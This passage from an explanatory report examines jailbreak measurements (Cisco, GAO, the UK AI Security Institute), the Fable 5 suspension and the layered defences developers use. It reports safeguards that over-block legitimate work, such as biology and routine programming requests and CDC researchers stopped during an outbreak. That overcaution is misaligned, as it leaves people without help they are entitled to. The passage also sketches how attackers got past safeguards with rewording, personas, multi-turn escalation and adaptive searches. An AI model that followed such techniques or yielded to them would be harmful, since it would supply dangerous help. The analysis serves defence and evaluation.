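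Some of this help was ordinary information given in the wrong context. For example, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user asking about violence at a school. A developer would fix such a failure by changing what the model refuses, whereas a jailbreak bypasses a refusal the developer has already trained into the model.

A fair test of a jailbreak sends the same requests with and without it and compares the success rates. By that measure, the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 added 28 percentage points. Their average success rate of 69% includes requests that the model would have answered without a jailbreak.

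### Cisco's comparison of single messages and conversations

In one of the larger comparisons of 2026, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the network-equipment company Cisco tested 15 closed models from five developers. They sent each model 2,006 hostile prompts as single messages. They also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it up, adopting a persona or escalating gradually. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the 15, counting Grok with and without reasoning as two, as Cisco did.

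| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe against single-message attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Multi-turn attacks may have higher success rates on both models partly because they give the attacker more chances. At GPT-5.4's single-message rate, five independent tries would succeed at least once 13% of the time, about half the 24.7% measured for multi-turn attacks.

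Amazon's models, by contrast, had lower attack success rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-message test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all. An attacker who can continue a conversation shouldn't do worse than one limited to a single message, so the two tests probably differed in more than length. One possible explanation is their subjects. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among the single messages, while the conversations covered subjects such as murder and bomb threats. Comparing models within one column is therefore safer than comparing the two columns.

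The result for Grok 4.1 Fast is easier to interpret because only one setting changed. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks. A deployer can often choose such a setting, perhaps to save money or time, without knowing that it affects safety. Test results for a model may therefore be of little use in judging the same model in another configuration.

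Conley and Chang acknowledge the limits of their figures. They chose prompts partly because they were known to work well, and they did not recheck the verdicts from Cisco's own labelling process. With about 470 multi-turn attacks per model, a difference of two or three points between models means little. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. A consumer chatbot may therefore do better than the table suggests, but a company that builds its own application starts with something closer to what Cisco tested.

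Press coverage made the results sound more specific than they were. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline adds that success rates reached 88%. Cisco reports that figure for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, across all subjects in the multi-turn test, not for questions about biological weapons specifically. Conley and Chang do cite other researchers' five-turn results, including an attacking agent that succeeded against more than 90% of its targets.

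### The GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, tested whether someone posing as an ordinary customer could get a usable plan for an attack from a chatbot. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October and released on 18 November, describes covert tests that its investigators ran in the spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms at the time. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

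All four platforms produced information that the GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four named specific targets, and three suggested a time. Each platform at times refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with what the GAO calls common techniques. The GAO did not disclose the prompts or which platform gave which result.

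*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and invented personas with little knowledge of AI. They started with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the last reply. They had agreed to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but they jailbroke each one in less than 12.

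The investigators judged the information with unusual care. They consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and checked whether buying the materials would alert anyone. They did not build anything and could not check every step. "Viable" meant that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, not that the attack would succeed.

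OpenAI judged its own part of the test differently. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. But the GAO judged that ChatGPT, like the others, had produced a viable plan. Both findings can be true because OpenAI assessed individual replies, while the GAO assessed the outcome of a whole campaign. At OpenAI's failure rate, the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in 325 independent tries. The tries were hardly independent, but someone who needs only a few bad answers can succeed even when nearly every reply looks acceptable.

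Kevin Walsh, who led the work, rejected a similar defence. He said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that one company had sorted more than 300 prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something less harmful. He thought the safeguards had still failed because the investigators got what they were after.

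The GAO tested each platform only once, which limits what anyone can infer. All four campaigns succeeded, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if only 47% of such campaigns worked. The results also cannot be used to rank the platforms, because the platforms faced different scenarios and their names were concealed. All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, and nobody has published a repeat of the test.

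According to GAO, the information in the plans was not new, but the platforms combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. The harm would come from saving an attacker time and effort, which makes it hard to say whether any single answer was dangerous.

### Hours of expert work

Success rates are a poor measure of how well a model resists attackers who keep going until they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore also measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for some kinds of malicious request.

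In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, puts the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute's testers still jailbroke every system they tried. Davies attributes the improvement to the developers' effort and investment, because differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. A company therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to jailbreak.

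Protection also varied within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on a few catastrophic risks. A company worried about other risks, such as abuse of its customers or fraudulent paperwork, may have little more protection than the model had on those other subjects.

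The GAO's 12 hours and the institute's 7 hours measure different things. The GAO's investigators posed as people with little expertise and needed one plan on one subject. The institute's specialists were looking for a technique that would work across many requests. Such a technique is harder to find, but whoever finds one can share it.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers who automate the search pay mostly for computing and for accounts that the developer has not yet closed, and neither expense is included in a count of expert hours.

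### The suspension of Fable 5

None of these measurements shows how serious a particular jailbreak is. That question became urgent three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

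Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It took only a three-word request to repair some code, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order, issued under export-control powers, barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

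Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the flaws found using that jailbreak were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic added that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, so requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release.

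The company later published a comparison to support this. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit.

The government's side is less well documented. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a post by David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly issued the order. The article also cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group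 had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence the officials had.

Katie Moussouris did not consider Amazon's technique a jailbreak, and she told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person quoted by Axios called the order a "de-facto licensing regime".

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were of little use to an attacker, since the same answers were available elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because a demonstration on simple flaws shows only the least that a bypass can do. An official could reasonably worry that the same request, applied to better-protected software, would draw out abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such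 abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Both statements come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Moussouris's reading is more independent, although Anthropic showed her the report.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, with a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

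A second dispute that month was also about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 using several cooperating agents. He posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, and screenshots on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. On 30 June the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

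### A draft scale of severity

Developers and governments had no agreed way to settle such arguments. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The five levels are none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

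An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | other tools or weaker models can do the same | it gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | how many different targets or tasks the technique works on | a single vulnerability | many targets or types of attack |
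| Ease of weaponisation | how much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | skilled prompting and many retries | success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on that axis ends the assessment at level 0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the technique has produced a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

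Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a logging component that a huge number of programs contained. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find this flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because the capability gain would have been large. If someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the jailbreak is at level 0, because Log4Shell is public knowledge and every scanner detects it, so attackers no longer need a model to find it.

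The scale favours Anthropic when applied to the Amazon report. The technique was very easy to use and to discover, so it would score high on those two axes. But if weaker models could do everything in the report, its capability gain would be zero and the assessment would end at level 0. An official who rejected Anthropic's comparison would reach a different level, so the result depends on whether weaker models could in fact do the same things, which the scale can't establish.

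If we measure a jailbreak's severity by what it adds to other available tools, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe each time a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even as attackers' total abilities grow. This measure is reasonable for deciding which bug to fix first, but poor for judging how much danger the public faces.

The draft also covers only cybersecurity, so assessors could not use it to grade the GAO's bomb plans or Cisco's results on hate speech. They would also struggle to apply it to the GAO's central finding, that chatbots save an attacker weeks of work without revealing anything new, unless they counted saved time as a capability gain. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams that involve no malware from the classifiers the scale builds on. It also doesn't regard revealing a system prompt as a security risk, since it publishes its own, but a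 company with confidential pricing rules in its system prompt might.

The four axes describe what an outside attacker gains from a model. For a deployer, the largest omission is the company's own losses, such as those from leaked customer records, a false work order or an agent that changes the wrong setting. A level 0 jailbreak of a public chatbot could still embarrass the company that runs it or cost it money.

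### When a jailbreak elsewhere stops the supply

Nobody had attacked the customers who lost Fable 5 on 12 June, and their own security made no difference. If the pump maker had built its maintenance assistant on Fable 5, its technicians would have lost it on a Friday evening because of a report about software flaws. Even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order only to foreign nationals, a plant in Germany would still have lost access. Companies that bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services could not count on the 1 July date, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

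Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer who had already tested its application on an older Claude model could have switched within hours. A customer would need a second supplier if an order covered the whole company or a failure affected all its models. In either case, the customer would need to test the backup model before an outage, because two models may respond differently to the same system prompt.

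A supplier's response to jailbreaks can also change a service that remains available. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that blocks more ordinary programming requests and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer's software might therefore get a weaker answer than it did in early June, even if the customer has changed nothing. Anthropic also requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which some companies' confidentiality agreements may not allow.

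Stricter safeguards can block legitimate users when they most need help. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions stopped researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026) describes a company that had to use a Chinese model while dealing with a breach by an OpenAI model, because refusals by a leading US model hindered its work. The letter also warns that customers may keep US models out of critical workflows if they cannot rely on access to them.

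## Which defences protect consumer chatbots, and how well do they hold?

Developers protect public chatbots with account limits, safety classifiers, refusal training, and later review and repair. These layers stop most jailbreak attempts, and the best classifiers do so while refusing very few harmless requests. No published defence has held against every skilled attacker with time to adapt, so the layers mainly make jailbreaks slower to find and easier to notice. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

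### Accounts and limits

Before a chatbot processes a message, the developer can check who sent it. The developer can reserve a model for customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can also limit how much each account sends and suspend accounts that break its rules. Luo and Han (2026) note in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that providers may also apply stricter filters to accounts that have repeatedly violated their policies.

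The other layers depend on such limits, because even an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed if a user can repeat it enough times. But suspensions don't always stop a determined user, as the GAO's covert test showed.

### From written rules to an input classifier

Next, an input classifier checks the message. Anthropic has described its own in detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how to train one from written rules, so that the developer doesn't have to wait for real attacks to supply examples. The method has four steps:

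1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. One rule allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, and another blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover every rule, with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model that has read descriptions of existing techniques also invents new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
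4. The researchers train a language model on the results to tell harmful from harmless. They add ordinary questions written by contractors, to reduce false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks).

The third step addresses mismatched generalisation because the classifier trains on requests in many unusual forms. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers all generally improved detection. The rules about harmless content matter as much as the others, because without them the classifier would block too much. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

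### The model's own refusals

A message that passes the input classifier reaches the model, which may still refuse it. Sharma and colleagues measured how much the model's refusals help, using a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model with it to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The comparison understates how much safety training helps against ordinary users, because the testers wrote these prompts to get past safeguards, often by rewording a question until it looked harmless.

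Some developers also train models to reason about what the user wants and which safety rules apply before they help or refuse. This should help against disguised requests, because the model can decode them before it responds. It should also help with shallow safety training, because whether the model refuses no longer depends on the first few words of its reply. This explanation fits the gains that Xu and colleagues credit partly to such training, and Cisco's results for Grok with reasoning on. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since ActorBreaker still often worked on o1-mini, a reasoning model.

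### Checking the reply as it appears

Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier cannot wait for the end. Anthropic's 2025 version estimates after every token how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. It cannot take back words that the user has already seen, so the decision depends on the highest estimate so far:

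score after token t = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

One mistaken high estimate can therefore cut off a long, harmless answer. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, so the researchers began with each token's own estimate and gradually switched to the maximum.

A good classifier can still fail because of the software around it. During testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak.

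### What the 2025 classifiers stopped

Anthropic first tested a deliberately strict prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). About 183 took an active part. They tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single technique that got detailed answers to all ten would have earned $15,000.

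In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports the testers submitted, nine answered more than six questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five. Many of the better reports exploited the automatic grading more than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that scored points by covering a lot of material.

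The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers expanded the rules on harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They then tested this version, with rules covering only chemical weapons, against thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

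The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. This is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Human attackers eventually beat the improved system. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in February 2025 trying to make a public demonstration answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak and another used a nearly universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

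Two conditions made the demonstration easier to beat than a real product. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, even though it could have studied the attacks and retrained them.

### The 2026 successor

The original input classifier checked only the question, and the output classifier only the answer. Attackers exploited this with exchanges in which neither half looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the reply together with the question.

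The disguises these attacks need also make the chatbot less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way may receive poor advice. But the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the chatbot less.

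The exchange classifier increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by 50%, so the researchers put a classifier that used less compute in front of it. This first classifier passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. It could raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only led to a closer check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a similar arrangement, but its first classifier looks for dangerous topics, such as biology, instead of jailbreak attempts.

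The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the chatbot's model produces anyway:

estimated probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at one token, *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either does alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether that traffic is blocked.

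The table compares four designs. A serious flaw means that an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
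| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier (final) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. If the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, a system that needs 3.5% as much as they did would add less than 1%. The fall in refusals is less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they measured only 0.073% when they tested the older design themselves.

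A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the classifier blocks 50 requests in every 100,000, and most of those blocked requests may still be harmless. If one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches every such attempt, then 49 of the 50 blocked requests are harmless.

The evidence for greater robustness rests on a small number of serious flaws. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final design in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the design in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools, but the researchers report no such expert test of the final design.

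### The safety margin in Fable 5

A classifier scores each request, and the software blocks those that reach a threshold the developer chooses. For Fable 5, Anthropic set this threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly less dangerous than they are. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unblock only requests that Anthropic would have been willing to allow.

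Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers divide requests into four groups, which Anthropic published after the model's return in July:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing and security assessments of industrial control systems. Anthropic blocks this too, until it can better identify legitimate users.
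- Low-risk work of the same kind, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, and most of the safety margin lies here.
- Benign work, such as debugging, managing patches and analysing logs. The classifiers should allow this but sometimes block it.

Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, reached only the margin or borderline requests. That judgement depends on where the company draws the lines between the groups.

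Fable 5 handed over to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions at launch, including those with real misuse, according to an Anthropic figure reported by The Hacker News (2026). The share was far higher for some users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

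Independent tests triggered the same safeguards. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it, for an overall pass rate of 22.0%. If the overall rate is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them.

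In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results. Anthropic has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists less restrictive safeguards on some of its other models.

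Another group of classifiers was meant to stop people using Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic initially didn't tell users when these classifiers intervened. After complaints, it made the interventions visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Users who know a request was blocked can at least rephrase it or report a mistake, instead of seeing what looks like a bad answer.

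For Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is possible if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The company defines a false positive here as a block the classifier was not intended to make, so the count may leave out harmless requests that the margin blocks on purpose.

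### Reviewing stored conversations

Developers also review conversations for misuse after they have ended. These reviews can reveal patterns that a check on a single exchange would miss, such as one account asking for a dangerous procedure in small pieces over several days. They can use slower and more expensive methods, but by then the user already has the answer. They also require the developer to keep the conversations, which is why Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days.

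Classifiers help reviewers even when they fail to stop a jailbreak, because most attackers trigger them many times before succeeding. Anthropic suggests monitoring users who repeatedly trigger them. In the test of its final 2026 design, 198,000 attempts uncovered one serious flaw. If the company had closed each account after 100 attempts, the testers would have needed almost 2,000 accounts. Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers act on these warnings.

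### Repair and bug bounties

Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can add examples of the technique to the classifier's training data. Anthropic did this after Amazon's report on Fable 5, but the change also caused more false positives for programmers.

Bounties are meant to ensure that the developer hears of a jailbreak before a criminal uses it. Anthropic paid testers $95,000 during the prototype's trial, on top of the prizes for the public demonstration, and opened a similar HackerOne programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

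Repairs last only until someone finds a variant that the new training data don't cover, and software such as Ma and colleagues' agent can produce variants quickly.

### Comparing and combining defences

Researchers have usually tested defences one at a time and under different conditions. Luo and Han compared 15 defences, alone and in combination, against jailbreaks sent as single messages. Some defences check the input, some modify it before it reaches the model, and others check the output. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and kept five that worked well on undefended models. They gave related attacks the same number of queries and counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. They also measured how much each defence lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

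On two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the best single input check cut attack success by 80% and the best single output check by 71%. The best single method for modifying the input cut it by only 18%. One of these methods, RPO, adds text automatically optimised to prevent harmful answers. It cut attack success by only 2%, and it lowered answer quality by 16% on three other models, Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

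Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences, each for a different priority. The table gives the fall in attack success for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the change in answer quality for the other three models, and the delay for a small version of Llama 3. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the system refused when the same defences protected GPT-5.4-mini.

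| Priority | Defences | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | two input checks, one modification, three output checks | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6% |
| Answer quality | two input checks, two output checks | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 8.0% |
| Low memory use | two input checks | 86.7% | −9.6% | none | 1.2% |

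Layered defences add less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. In the second combination, the input checks alone let through about 18% of otherwise successful attacks, and the output checks alone about 16%. If they failed independently, about 3% would get past both. The measured share was 5.4%, probably because an attack that gets past one check is more likely to get past another.

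The combinations also cut attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The tests did not include the most advanced models, because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs. They also did not include conversations of several turns, which are harder to filter, as Xu and colleagues found with Llama Guard.

### Attackers who adapt

Luo and Han chose their attacks before adding any defences, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt the attack to it. This difference mattered for Fable 5. The Hacker News reports that, before launch, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the model and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Amazon's researchers bypassed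 them within three days of the release, although what they obtained may have been harmless.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated inputs, scored the results and used the most promising inputs to produce the next set. In one version, an attacking model learned from its scores through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. More than 500 people also attacked many of the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

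Two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, and both failed almost completely. RPO, which also did badly in Luo and Han's comparison, let through 96% of attacks by one method and 98% by another. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist harmful requests, let through 100%.

The other ten defences were aimed at prompt injection, and most of them did no better:

- Two defences that change the wording or layout of the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
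- Of two defences that retrain the model, one failed in every case and the other went from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.
- Three of four classifiers that look for injected instructions let through more than 90% of attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- Two defences rely on a hidden test that the attacker is assumed not to know. Attackers got past one of them, Data Sentinel, in every case. The other, MELON, let through 76%, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

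People were still better attackers than software. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them.

Nasr and colleagues show that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security, but not that every commercial safeguard is equally weak. Their automated attacks on the four classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score, which public chatbots don't reveal, and nobody suspended the attackers' accounts. Three of those classifiers were small models, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences tested. Attackers have also beaten versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but only after far more work.

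### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Nasr and colleagues ignored the cost of an attack because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Computer security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works and have plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure, and none of the 12 defences they tested was secure. Adding more filters didn't fix this in their tests. They accept, however, that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

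Anthropic agrees that making a model fully robust is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks difficult, keep most of them minor, and find the serious ones before criminals do. Sharma and colleagues argue that this could prevent harm because a novice making a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't easily tell which ones are wrong. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If a project had ten steps and each had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the novice would get all ten only 0.6% of the time.

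The calculation is less reassuring if the attacker can retry failed steps, or if one technique works on every step. That's why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Sharing also weakens the argument, because one expert may spend 30 hours on a technique that thousands of others can then copy. Automated searches like the AI Security Institute's may also reduce the effort needed to find one.

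Monitoring and repair are the best answer to these objections, because a technique that many people copy is easier to notice and block, but they only work if the developer acts before the harm is done. Making jailbreaks harder is therefore a reasonable defence against projects that need many answers over days or weeks, because the developer has time to detect the attempt. It helps much less where a single success is enough, such as one message that makes an agent send out a confidential file.

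## How does prompt injection against companies compare with jailbreaking?

Prompt injection is often harder to recognise than jailbreaking, because the attacker's text may contain no request that a chatbot would normally refuse. Researchers have used it to extract private data from widely sold office software. The newest models resist known injections much better than 2025 models did. Attackers who can keep adjusting their text still succeed often enough to matter, although few real incidents are known.

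### Customers who manipulate a company's bot

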